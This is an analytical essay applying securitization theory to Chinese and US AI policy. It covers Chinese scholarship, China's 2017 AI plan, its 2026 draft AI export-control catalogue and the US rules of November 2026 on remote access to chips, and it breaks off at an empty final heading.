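# How the Chinese Government and Chinese Scholars View the Securitization of AI

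## What securitization means and how Chinese writers use the word

In the study of international relations, securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to something that must survive, so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. China's government accuses the United States of doing this with artificial intelligence, though in its own words. In Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping urged other countries to oppose "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI (Ng and Chan, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, 2026). The complaint is largely about US rules that block Chinese access to advanced AI chips. China has itself treated AI as a matter of national security since at least July 2017, when the State Council, its cabinet, released a national plan for the technology. Chinese scholars have adopted the academic concept of securitization,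 but they use it slightly differently from the way diplomats use the phrase about overstretching national security.

### The theory and its parts

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave securitization theory its standard form in *Security* (1998). The "Copenhagen School" is named after the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, to which Buzan and Wæver belonged. Most earlier scholars treated security as a condition that exists whether or not anybody talks about it. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver instead treated the word "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as a promise or a bet does. An official who calls a development a security matter claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to block it. Wæver concluded that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so".

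Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes the parts of this act, citing the 1998 book. A securitizing actor, usually someone with authority, declares that a referent object faces a threat to its existence. The referent object is whatever has a claim to survive, most often the state, though it can be an industry, a national identity or an ecosystem. The actor then asks an audience, which may be the public or a political, military or economic elite, to accept an emergency measure. Until the audience agrees, the actor has made only a "securitizing move".

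In May 2025 the US government warned companies not to use Huawei's Ascend AI chips, as Zhao reported in *China urges US to stop tech suppression* (2025). In securitization terms, the government was the actor, American national security the referent object and Chinese chips the threat. The audience was the companies and, less directly, Congress and allied governments. The measure, a warning against one firm's commercial product, was unusual, but export licensing is routine administrative law in most large economies, so it is debatable how far such rules lie outside normal politics. The survey article *‘Securitization’ revisited* notes that some later theorists no longer separate "normal" from "exceptional" politics.

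According to the same survey, the audience is the theory's weak point, because the Copenhagen School never said how to recognize acceptance or whose acceptance counts. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair failed to win the British public's moral support but still obtained a formal mandate from Parliament. The original theory has no rule for deciding which audience's response determines whether Iraq was securitized in Britain. The problem is harder in a one-party state, where open refusal is rare.

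The theory also doesn't establish whether a threat is real. Traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism, but governments have used only terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights. This comparison shows how societies rank dangers, not that terrorism is imaginary. Likewise, proving that Washington has securitized Chinese AI doesn't establish whether Chinese AI endangers the United States, which would take separate evidence, such as evidence about its military use.

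American talk about AI is also less uniform than the charge implies. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) coded twenty-five texts from US government bodies, technical organizations and news media. They found two ways of speaking, one that names an adversary, stresses urgency and calls for extraordinary measures, and another that describes diffuse risks and calls for precaution and regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI belonged mostly to the second kind, and a State Department statement from 2024 contained no security framing at all. The sample is small and hand-picked, but it is enough to show that "the American securitization of AI" describes only one strand of US policy, at least for the Biden years.

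Desecuritization is the reverse process, moving an issue out of security politics and back into ordinary politics, trade or regulation. According to an overview on E-International Relations, the Copenhagen School generally prefers it because its members regard treating an issue as a security matter as a failure of normal politics. Critics answer that some dangers, especially the climate crisis, deserve emergency treatment. The same dispute could arise over AI.

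### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word for securitization is *anquanhua*, which combines the noun *anquan* with a suffix that works like "-ization". *Anquan* covers both safety (a system does no harm) and security (protection from an adversary). English translators therefore have to choose between the two words, and the translation no longer shows that the Chinese terms are related.

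| Chinese | Romanized | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 安全 | anquan | safety; security |
| 安全化 | anquanhua | securitization |
| 去安全化 | qu anquanhua | desecuritization |
| 泛安全化 | fan anquanhua | pan-securitization: the spread of security thinking to more and more issues |
| 泛化国家安全 | fanhua guojia anquan | "overstretching national security", the official phrase |
| 总体国家安全观 | zongti guojia anquan guan | the holistic view of national security |

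*Anquan* can be translated as "safety" or "security", and translations of Xi's Shanghai speech differ. Xi asked how *anquan* could be guaranteed once algorithms take part in decisions. The bilingual text edited by the newsletter Sinocism, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), has "safety", while the state news agency Xinhua's version, in Yicai's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026), has "security". To an English reader, "safety" suggests a worry about faulty machines, while "security" may suggest hackers or foreign powers. The word occurs twice in the title of a national standard for generative AI, and translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used both English words: "Cybersecurity Technology – Basic Safety Requirements". In its note on the draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for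 Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, CSET adds that the rules chiefly aim to stop AI systems from producing content the Communist Party objects to, from pornography and defamation to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

Some foreigners overestimate how closely Chinese intentions on AI safety match Western ones, and others underestimate it. Major Chinese AI companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan* in December 2024, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) treats it as a perfect example of an imagined convergence with Western safety concerns. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Contributors to The Strategist, an Australian policy site, say instead that Beijing's definition of AI safety puts the regime's security above human wellbeing. That claim doesn't fit every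 Chinese document. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes a Chinese framework, developed by regulators, academics and companies, that pairs specific AI risks with technical countermeasures. *Anquan* in a Chinese text can mean a reliable model, a censored one or a defended network, and writers often mean more than one of these.

Xi's holistic view of national security, which he put forward in 2014, broadens the word further. It covers politics, the economy, technology, culture and other fields, including the polar regions and the deep sea. Two decades earlier, Wæver had warned against this kind of expansion in response to peace researchers who wanted to add welfare and the environment to the security agenda. He argued that if security includes every good thing, the concept loses its content and people come to treat more issues as matters of threat and defence. He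 was not writing about China, but his objection applies to Xi's doctrine with little adjustment.

Chinese officials instead apply the phrase "overstretching the concept of national security" to foreign governments, in a range of trade and investment disputes. The commerce ministry, MOFCOM, used it in September 2025 when Washington added more Chinese firms to its Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers can sell them. The foreign ministry used it about a US import ban on humanoid robots, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. overstretching concept of national security* (2026). Officials also used it in a warning to Britain over an investment by a Chinese wind-turbine maker, according to Xinhua's *China warns UK against overstretching national security concept* (2025).

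"Overstretching" and "securitization" are related terms with different meanings. Anyone who says a concept has been overstretched assumes that it has a proper limit and that they know where it is. MOFCOM accordingly calls national security a "pretext", which is a claim about American motives. The Copenhagen theory describes how an issue becomes a security issue, without assuming a proper limit or addressing motives. Chinese officials are therefore making the stronger claim and would need stronger evidence for it.

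### Who speaks for China

These texts differ in authority. Plans and regulations from the State Council bind ministries and local governments. The foreign ministry states positions at its daily briefings, and MOFCOM answers American trade measures and administers China's own. State media carry the approved wording. Xi and the Politburo, the two dozen or so leading officials of the Communist Party, rank above all of these bodies. The Politburo's group study sessions are strong signals of priority. The newsletter AI Safety in China counts the April 2025 session as the first on AI since 2018. Outsiders get only summaries of these sessions, which is one reason Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, rates the public Shanghai speech so highly in DigiChina's *Forum*.

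University centres occupy a middle position. Some of their members explain policy after it is made. Within days of Xi's speech, Yao Xu of Fudan University was interpreting it on state television, according to CGAIG's *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026). Other members have some influence on policy. A Carnegie Endowment study of China's AI safety network (2025) names Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who founded a security centre at Tsinghua University, and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council.

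Most scholars are neither of these. An academic article on securitization is good evidence of which arguments circulate and which an editor will print, but weak evidence of what the government will do. It is most informative where the author concedes something a spokesperson would not.

### Two Chinese accounts of how security spreads

Ding Di was a doctoral student and associate research fellow at Tongji University in Shanghai when he published his account of how the United States securitized its relations with China. A Ministry of Education project on national security strategy funded the work. Ding (2023), *美国对华关系安全化评析* (roughly, "An assessment of the securitization of US relations with China"), describes two steps. American leaders first tie an issue to national security, then name a "threat agent" to blame for the danger. They began with trade, when the Trump administration declared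 that economic security was national security and named China as the agent because of its "unfair trade". Technology followed because it is closely linked to trade. In October 2021, a US counterintelligence agency warned companies and universities about working with Chinese partners in five fields, including AI and semiconductors. In cultural and academic exchange, suspicion spread from the Chinese government to ethnic Chinese in the United States and to groups friendly to China.

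Ding argues that Washington continues a policy that hurts it because it has caught itself in three traps. The first concerns identity. Once politicians have made China the enemy, they lose the cooperation they need on other problems, which then get worse and make the enemy seem more necessary. Ding writes that Joe Biden tried to soften the label as a candidate in 2019 but gave way to public pressure. The second trap concerns motive. Toughness on China wins elections and holds a divided Congress together, so politicians benefit whether or not the country becomes safer. If the policy fails, they push harder. The third concerns means. Sanctions miss their aim, but dropping them would be too damaging for any government, and Washington ends up asking for cooperation while adding new restrictions.

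The argument about motive is the best of the three. It explains why a policy can continue after it stops producing results. The Copenhagen School hardly considers this because it focuses on the single speech act. The argument would apply to any government that benefits at home from a foreign threat.

The argument about means rests on thinner evidence. Ding cites an estimate that the trade dispute cost 245,000 American jobs, and a Boston Consulting Group forecast that US chip firms could lose 8 per cent of the world market and 16 per cent of their revenue if export controls continued. But the forecast dates from March 2020, and he uses it to support a statement about losses already suffered. Both figures measure American losses, not whether the controls achieved their declared purpose of slowing Chinese technology. Early in the article, Ding himself grants that Washington reached its "so-called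 security goals" in the short term. He also asserts that China's threat to the United States comes mostly from the prejudices of American politicians, but his account of how the threat was talked up is not enough to support that conclusion.

He makes concessions that are absent from official statements. He says that securitization is neither good nor bad in itself, that it can put a new risk on the agenda and create the means of dealing with it, and that it worked as a tool of mobilization in the Cold War. He also thinks it is unrealistic to expect Washington to desecuritize relations soon. He proposes that both governments shift from mobilizing their publics to managing risks, with channels of communication and a "firewall" between disputes. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw on American texts and reach a similar preference for risk management.

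Ye (2024) reports in *泛安全化背景下的国际信任缺失与重构* ("The loss and rebuilding of international trust against the background of pan-securitization") that Chinese scholars have no agreed definition of pan-securitization. Ye Hailin is deputy director of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the state's main research body in the social sciences. Some scholars define pan-securitization as the excessive widening of what counts as security. Others define it as a late stage of securitization, and two authors hold that securitization always reaches that stage. Ye sorts it into three forms. In the first, states pursue absolute security in military matters, as he thinks both NATO and Russia did over Ukraine. In the second, they use shared problems such as climate change and vaccines as weapons against rivals. In the third, they treat matters that were never about security as questions of survival.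 His examples are chip supply, uses of AI, infrastructure and student exchange.

Ye's main contribution is to describe a feedback loop. When states label more and more things a threat, they weaken the common rules, and other states feel less safe. This reduces trust, which he defines as a positive expectation about another state's abilities and intentions. States that distrust each other cooperate less and look after themselves, and so they find still more threats. A quarrel over one subject also damages confidence in others, as happened between Europe and the United States under Trump. Ye sees a shift in power as the underlying cause. The share of the five BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) in world output rose from 17 to almost 26 per cent between 2008 and 2022, while that of the United States, the European Union and Japan fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

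The loop is plausible and resembles what Western theorists call the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions alarm another. It can arise without any state meaning harm, but Ye blames a declining hegemon. He illustrates the loop with examples but does not measure trust. He gives AI little more than a sentence, arguing that the West protects its dominance through technical standards, military uses and control of supply chains. His remedy is multilateralism together with Xi's global initiatives on development, security and civilization. This fits badly with his own analysis, because a government that already distrusts Beijing has no evident reason to adopt Beijing's principles as a way to rebuild trust.

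### The same test for China

Neither Ding nor Ye applies the concept to China. Ding mentions China's Unreliable Entity List and Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, but only as responses to American pressure. Ye writes that states other than the hegemon also practise pan-securitization, because they have to withstand pressure from both the hegemon and the rising power, but he seems to include the rising power only as a state that others react to. Neither mentions the holistic view of national security, although it treats technology and culture as security matters, which Ye criticizes others for doing.

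Securitization theory also applies to a state that says it is responding to others. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM 2026) tightened controls on exports to Japan of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, after the Japanese leader had hinted at armed intervention over Taiwan. The ministry cited "national security and interests". Like the Huawei case, this one has an actor, a referent object, a threat and a measure. China's export control law also applies to foreign companies that re-export Chinese goods. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, points out that only the United States had previously claimed such a power, and that China had strongly criticized it for doing so.

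Jinghan Zeng applies the test to AI in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021). He concludes from official Chinese discourse that the central government is securitizing AI, driven by old anxieties about technological backwardness and by the needs of regime security, both heightened by great-power tension. The audiences he identifies are local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public, all of whom Beijing wants to mobilize. He thinks securitization helps to persuade them but pushes policy towards an inward-looking techno-nationalism that could seriously harm China's AI industry and its ambition to lead.

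## How the Chinese state itself treats AI as a security matter

In 2017 the Chinese government cited national security when it worried about the AI technology that China lacked. By October 2026 it was citing national security again, this time in a proposal to stop some of China's own AI technology from leaving the country. A check of Zeng's claim that Beijing is securitizing AI can start with the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council released on 20 July 2017 to set the country's AI goals up to 2030.

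### Security in the 2017 plan

The State Council opens the plan with the opportunity for China to gain a "first-mover advantage" in AI, and discusses foreign rivals only afterwards. It calls AI "a new focus of international competition" (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017, *Full Translation*) and adds that the major developed countries are using AI to become more competitive and protect their own security. It argues that China's situation has become "more complex", so China must plan AI development at the national level. One of its stated purposes is "effectively protecting national security".

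Much of the plan's security content is domestic. According to the plan, AI will help officials "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so play an "irreplaceable role" in keeping society stable. The passage on public safety calls for video analysis, biometric identification and new police products for criminal investigation and counter-terrorism. It also covers food safety, earthquakes and floods. The plan also describes AI itself as a possible danger to jobs, privacy, economic security and social stability, and calls for research into AI's effects on national security and state secrets.

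A separate part of the plan deals with military-civilian integration, the policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between the civilian economy and the armed forces. The State Council wanted regular channels between universities, research institutes, companies and the arms industry, with common technical standards and shared research platforms. It listed command and decision-making, war-gaming and defence equipment as military uses of AI. It also wanted technology from defence laboratories to be used in civilian products.

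The 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms, key equipment and high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers. The plan came out five years before Washington imposed broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022. Those controls therefore can't be the original cause of Beijing's worry about foreign chips, though they gave Beijing much more reason to worry.

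Most of the numerical targets are economic:

| By | Aim | Core AI industry (RMB) | Related industries (RMB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the advanced world level | over 150 billion | over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | over 400 billion | over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | over 1 trillion | over 10 trillion |

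Two of the plan's four basic principles promote markets and openness, but one of them also has a military purpose. Under "Market-Dominant", companies choose the technical route and lead on commercial product standards, while the government plans, regulates and provides security. Under "Open-Source and Open", companies, universities and researchers share their results. Elsewhere the State Council encouraged Chinese firms to buy companies abroad and invited foreign ones to open research centres in China. But the paragraph on open source also calls for civil-military integration, so the openness it describes includes sharing between Chinese laboratories and the Chinese military.

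### Securitization or industrial policy?

The plan's passage on international competition can be analyzed as a securitizing move. The State Council is the actor. The referent object is national security, though economic competitiveness is treated as almost equal to it. The audience is the ministries and local governments that must carry out the plan, along with companies and researchers.

The State Council warned that others will "seize the initiative" while China falls behind, but it named no hostile country and predicted no attack. In Ding's terms, it tied AI to national security without naming a "threat agent". Its measures are also ordinary: research funding, tax relief for small firms, recruitment of foreign talent and industrial parks. Many governments do the same for industries that nobody regards as a matter of survival.

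On this evidence, the passage is industrial policy in security language, or at most a securitizing move with very modest demands. In the theory, securitization involves measures outside normal politics. But the Chinese state can redirect money, researchers and companies without declaring an emergency, so a lack of extraordinary measures proves less in China than it would in the United States. The parts on policing and the military are better evidence for Zeng's argument, because their purposes go beyond growth.

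The plan's translators differed in emphasis in their analysis, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017). Rogier Creemers compared the plan to a list for Santa and thought some phrases were there only to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy. He thought the drafters cared mostly about domestic problems, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country, and that modernizing the military was one goal among others. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw the influence of the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing power and stood to run the programme. Elsa Kania gave more weight to defence and social control. She pointed out that facial recognition was already used to track down criminals and dissidents. She also expected the armed forces to draw on civilian advances, though she warned that adapting them for military use would not be straightforward.

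If Triolo and Webster are right, ministries may have used some of the security language to win money and authority for their programmes, rather than for defence or repression. Describing a programme as vital to the nation for this reason would still count as securitization if it worked, because the theory doesn't require the speaker to be sincere.

### The audiences at home

The 2017 plan includes measures for each of the four audiences that Zeng thinks Beijing wants to mobilize. Local governments get pilot zones and industrial parks, and companies get tax incentives and help with foreign acquisitions. Scholars get research money, new university departments and a role in think tanks and an advisory committee. The public gets AI courses in primary and secondary schools, and a media campaign to make AI's healthy development "a consensus in all of society".

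The mobilization is easy to document, but it's less clear that a sense of threat drives it, because most of these passages appeal to growth, better services or professional opportunity. The plan alone supports about half of Zeng's thesis, and the rest depends on the wider official discourse he studied.

Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, describes how local governments, one of these audiences, took the emphasis on competitiveness and national security as permission to compete with one another within limits set by Beijing. They put the economic potential of AI ahead of the central government's concern with security and defence. After American export bans, planners realized that subsidies from industry and local governments would not be enough to produce advanced processors, and from 2022 the central government took firmer control. In July 2025 Xi publicly criticized local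 governments for "reckless investment" in strategic industries.

Bartley concludes that securitization is proving effective, but his own figures on semiconductors are evidence against this. The government had aimed for 70 per cent self-sufficiency by 2025, and estimates for 2024 put it at about 30 per cent. His account does show that an audience can accept a security argument and then use it for its own ends, which is a problem for a theory that treats securitization as complete once the audience accepts the argument.

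### ChatGPT and the security of the regime

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, its success alarmed the Chinese government for two reasons. Officials feared losing ground to the United States in technology and strategy, as they had in 2017. They also saw an ideological danger to the regime itself, because a chatbot will write about almost anything a user asks, including subjects that Chinese censors keep off the internet.

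The government reacted by regulating generative AI to preserve domestic stability and by pushing ahead with China's own technology. The technical success of the Chinese company DeepSeek then caused anxiety in Washington and intensified the race. Zeng calls this a security dilemma. It resembles Ye's feedback loop, though in Zeng's version each side is alarmed by the other's progress.

This episode fits the concept of securitization better than the 2017 plan does, because it has a definite danger (a foreign product that produces uncensored text), a referent object (the Party's rule) and a set of restrictions. Yet Beijing had censored the internet for years before ChatGPT, so even here officials were extending a normal practice to a new technology. The episode also affects how one reads China's complaint against Washington, since Chinese officials took some of these measures in response to a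 domestic political worry that would have existed without American export controls.

### The talks of July 2026

For most of this period Beijing wanted Chinese AI to spread abroad, but by the summer of 2026 it was less sure. On 7 July, Reuters reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, three leading Chinese developers, to discuss limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The discussion included unreleased models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

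The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington institute that favours tighter US controls on China, gives more details from Reuters' reporting in *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). According to FDD, the commerce ministry considered simple licences for weaker models and closer monitoring for stronger ones, whether closed or open-source. The ministry also discussed harsher criminal penalties for distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. American companies have accused Chinese firms of distilling their models.

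Two recent events help to explain the timing. First, in June the US Commerce Department barred foreigners for about three weeks from using Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. The second event involved Manus, an AI start-up that developed its product in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for between 2 and 2.5 billion dollars. According to Rong (2026), *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (roughly, "No more running: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world"), Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks, the state planning agency's investment-security office prohibited the sale in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it would stay independent.

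### What the draft catalogue would control

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. The commerce ministry's Notice No. 48 (2026) covers 40 technologies, of which 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. Of the 40, 14 would be banned from export and 26 would need an export licence. The ministries took public comments until 15 November.

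Anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the deal. This rule applied immediately, includes deals already under way and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It covers sales of intellectual property, licences for use abroad and any change that puts the technology's owner under foreign control. The last of these is what Manus tried to do. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) ("What the 'Chinese AI ban' is about"), a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, reports that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, registered without trouble and went on to publish or license their models abroad.

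The main AI provisions are these:

| Treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Ban | Models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law; high-performance agents built for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure; AI that generates and mutates malicious code |
| Licence | Models trained on "important data", one class lower; the largest or most capable models; agents above set performance levels; AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities; some chip designs |
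| Automatic licence | New open-source releases; a Chinese company's own computing centres abroad; joint research using foreign resources |
| No control | Use through an API, app or website; lightweight versions on a user's own device; technology already published |

According to Rong, a model would need a licence if its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, if it had at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), or if its capabilities ranked in the world's top ten. Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps by themselves, have their own thresholds, including the ability to split a job into 20 or more steps at set rates of accuracy and success, and skill in choosing among at least 200 outside tools.

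One example is the search company Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which Rong lists as a closed model with more than 2 trillion parameters. Baidu would not need a licence to let foreign customers keep using it through an API, which sends their requests to the model on Baidu's servers. It would need one to install the model on a foreign customer's machines. In its published answers to reporters, the commerce ministry said that automatic licences could cover lower-risk cases, such as deployment on a company's own cloud abroad. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are also above the line, but Rong expects no real restriction on their open-source versions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the top ten, but its developer has already published it in full.

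Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) ("China restricts or bans exports of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power") made the same distinction between earlier open-source models, which fall outside the controls, and future ones, which get automatic licences. The October draft was therefore much milder on foreign access than the ideas Reuters had reported in July. It mainly affects the sale of a company or its know-how, and the delivery of a closed model to someone else's computers.

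### The reasons given

The commerce ministry's main argument is that AI could be misused to write malicious code for attacks on power grids, defence systems or government networks. It said that such technology in the hands of "non-state actors" could endanger both China and the rest of the world. Another aim, as translated in PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), is "ensuring that AI remains under human control". These are reasonable grounds for the ban on malicious-code technology, but they explain the rules on large models less well. A criminal can download an open-source model or, with more risk of detection, use a model through an API, and the draft leaves both routes largely open.

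Other features of the draft make more sense as ways to protect a technological lead. Whether a model ranks in the world's top ten depends on its competitors, so it could drop out because rivals improved, without becoming any less dangerous. The ministry also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. This has a security rationale, since controls achieve little when others sell the same thing, but a government protecting an industry would likely do it too.

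Chinese commentators openly gave economic reasons for the controls. In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, the trade professor Cui Fan said that the catalogue safeguards China's economic and technological interests and keeps its best technologies from being "cherry-picked" by foreigners. A solar executive told the paper that the policy opens up mature technology while protecting advanced technology. The ministry also justified the solar controls on national security grounds, citing uses in space and defence. Some solar cells do power satellites, but a security argument that covers both malicious code and polysilicon manufacturing is broad, and Chinese officials object to similar breadth in American trade policy.

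According to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), the ministry also said that such revisions had been routine since 2001, that other major economies have export controls too, and that the draft was not aimed at any country. The draft fits securitization theory awkwardly because the ministry named a serious danger more clearly than the State Council had in 2017 but presented the remedy as ordinary administration.

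Yuyuan Tantian contrasted the Chinese draft with the approach of the United States, which it argued sorts countries by how much it trusts them. The draft sorts mainly by technology and use, but it makes an exception for members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China initiated. They are to get "more convenience and support" when they need Chinese technology for training, sharing and joint rule-making.

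## China's official case against US export controls

The public comment period on China's draft export catalogue closed on 15 November 2026. Two days later, the commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls, because Washington had just extended its controls on AI chips to cover remote use as well as shipment. The complaint is that American security concerns are a pretext, that the real aim is to hold China back, that the measures are coercive and reach into other countries, and that they damage supply chains. Some of these claims are much better supported than others.

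### What the United States restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, issued the first broad rules on 7 October 2022. They cover advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and some chipmaking equipment, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The stated reason, repeated in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), was to restrict exports that would advance China's "military modernization and surveillance efforts". BIS released a second set of rules on 17 October 2023, which *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* describes as reinforcing limits on China's ability to buy advanced chips and make its own.

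US policy has since changed direction more than once. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications for some chips case by case instead of presuming denial (BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). The conditions in the Federal Register include checks against unauthorized remote use and a volume cap. A seller may ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships for use in the United States.

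The rule of 16 November 2026 closes a gap that let Chinese companies rent chips in foreign data centres even when shipping those chips to them in China required a licence. BIS had concluded in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

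*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the new requirements. Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold, roughly 760 Nvidia H200 chips, is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Exporters also need licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that chips will be diverted to China. Most buyers with an American parent company are exempt.

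### The exchange of November 2026

In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the rule would stop anyone from using data centres in third countries to bypass existing restrictions, and would keep sensitive technology from being used to threaten US national security. The press release did not mention China. But in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, called China "our foremost enemy" and said the rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race". In Ding's terms, BIS tied remote computing to national security, and Moolenaar identified China as the threat agent.

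Two Chinese ministries replied on 17 November. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun spoke of "typical economic coercion" and of long-arm jurisdiction, the Chinese government's term for applying a country's laws outside its territory (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry said that Washington was interfering in normal trade and had departed from an agreement between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The two governments were describing the same transactions:

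| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips abroad | A way around existing restrictions | Normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies |
| What is in danger | US national security | Chinese companies' rights, market rules, global supply chains |
| The new rule | Brings remote access into line with controls on shipments | Abuse of export controls, economic coercion, long-arm jurisdiction |
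| What comes next | Licences | Talks, or Chinese countermeasures |

Beijing has a good argument about the rentals. BIS had treated them as outside its rules since 2009, so the word "circumvent" makes a practice BIS had allowed sound like evasion. Morrison Foerster also calls BIS's current position on the legal status of earlier rental arrangements "contestable".

The ministries were trying to desecuritize the rentals, or move them back into ordinary commerce, by calling them normal trade. But after rejecting the American security claim, the commerce ministry made a Chinese one, ending its statement with a promise to defend China's own "sovereignty, security and development interests" (国家主权、安全、发展利益 in the Chinese text). Neither ministry addressed whether the Chinese military might use rented chips.

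The appeal to the presidents' agreement probably has a diplomatic purpose. President Trump arrived in Shenzhen the next day for talks with Xi, which left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), thinks officials in Beijing blame the latest restrictions on divisions within the US administration and therefore want to protect their relationship with Trump. By accusing Washington of straying from what Trump agreed, they can attack the rule without attacking him. The argument is factually weak because BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president, wrote the rule and directed its release.

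### Pretext and containment

Chinese ministries seldom offer the evidence needed to show that a US security reason is a pretext. They would have to show that American officials don't believe the reason or that it can't explain what those officials do. On 21 October 2026, the commerce ministry protested against an order that US federal civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI products. It referred to "so-called national security concerns" and said that Chinese companies provide safe services and obey local laws (Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)). This denies the concerns without addressing why a government might hesitate to run its offices on a rival's software.

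The ministry argued in more detail in July, after US officials reportedly considered sanctions over distillation. It accused Washington of "AI hegemony" and a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models and that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked to keep their access to them (China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026)). If this is right, distillation is common and Washington objects to it selectively, which is some evidence of a commercial motive. However, the companies' conduct is weak evidence of what their government believes.

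China's objection that the US overstretches the concept of national security is least convincing when the buyer has links to defence. On 12 November, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, known for aerospace and defence research, had bought H200 chips despite the controls. Mao said she was not aware of the specific situation and repeated that China opposes overstretching national security (Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026)). If officials give the same answer whoever the buyer is, that answer doesn't help distinguish an overstretched security claim from a reasonable one.

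The containment charge is better supported, mostly by American sources. BIS says its mission includes economic objectives and "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". Moolenaar welcomed the November rule partly because it protects a US lead. Morrison Foerster describes the controls since 2022 as part of an effort to limit the computing power Chinese companies can get for frontier AI models, for both military and civilian purposes. Slowing Chinese AI is therefore at least an expected result of the policy, and a goal for some American politicians.

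In Chinese official usage, however, containment means holding back China's development itself, and the easing of January 2026 is hard to square with that aim. A government trying to do this would have little reason to license advanced chips for China at all. The cap suggests the narrower aim of selling to China while staying ahead of it. The easing also weakens Washington's case, since it's not obvious why chips that were too dangerous to sell in 2025 became acceptable a few months later.

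Even great harm to Chinese civilian companies doesn't prove that American officials are insincere about the military danger. The same chips can train a customer-service chatbot or a system that selects military targets, so any effective limit on military uses will also hold back civilian ones.

### Jurisdiction, coercion and supply chains

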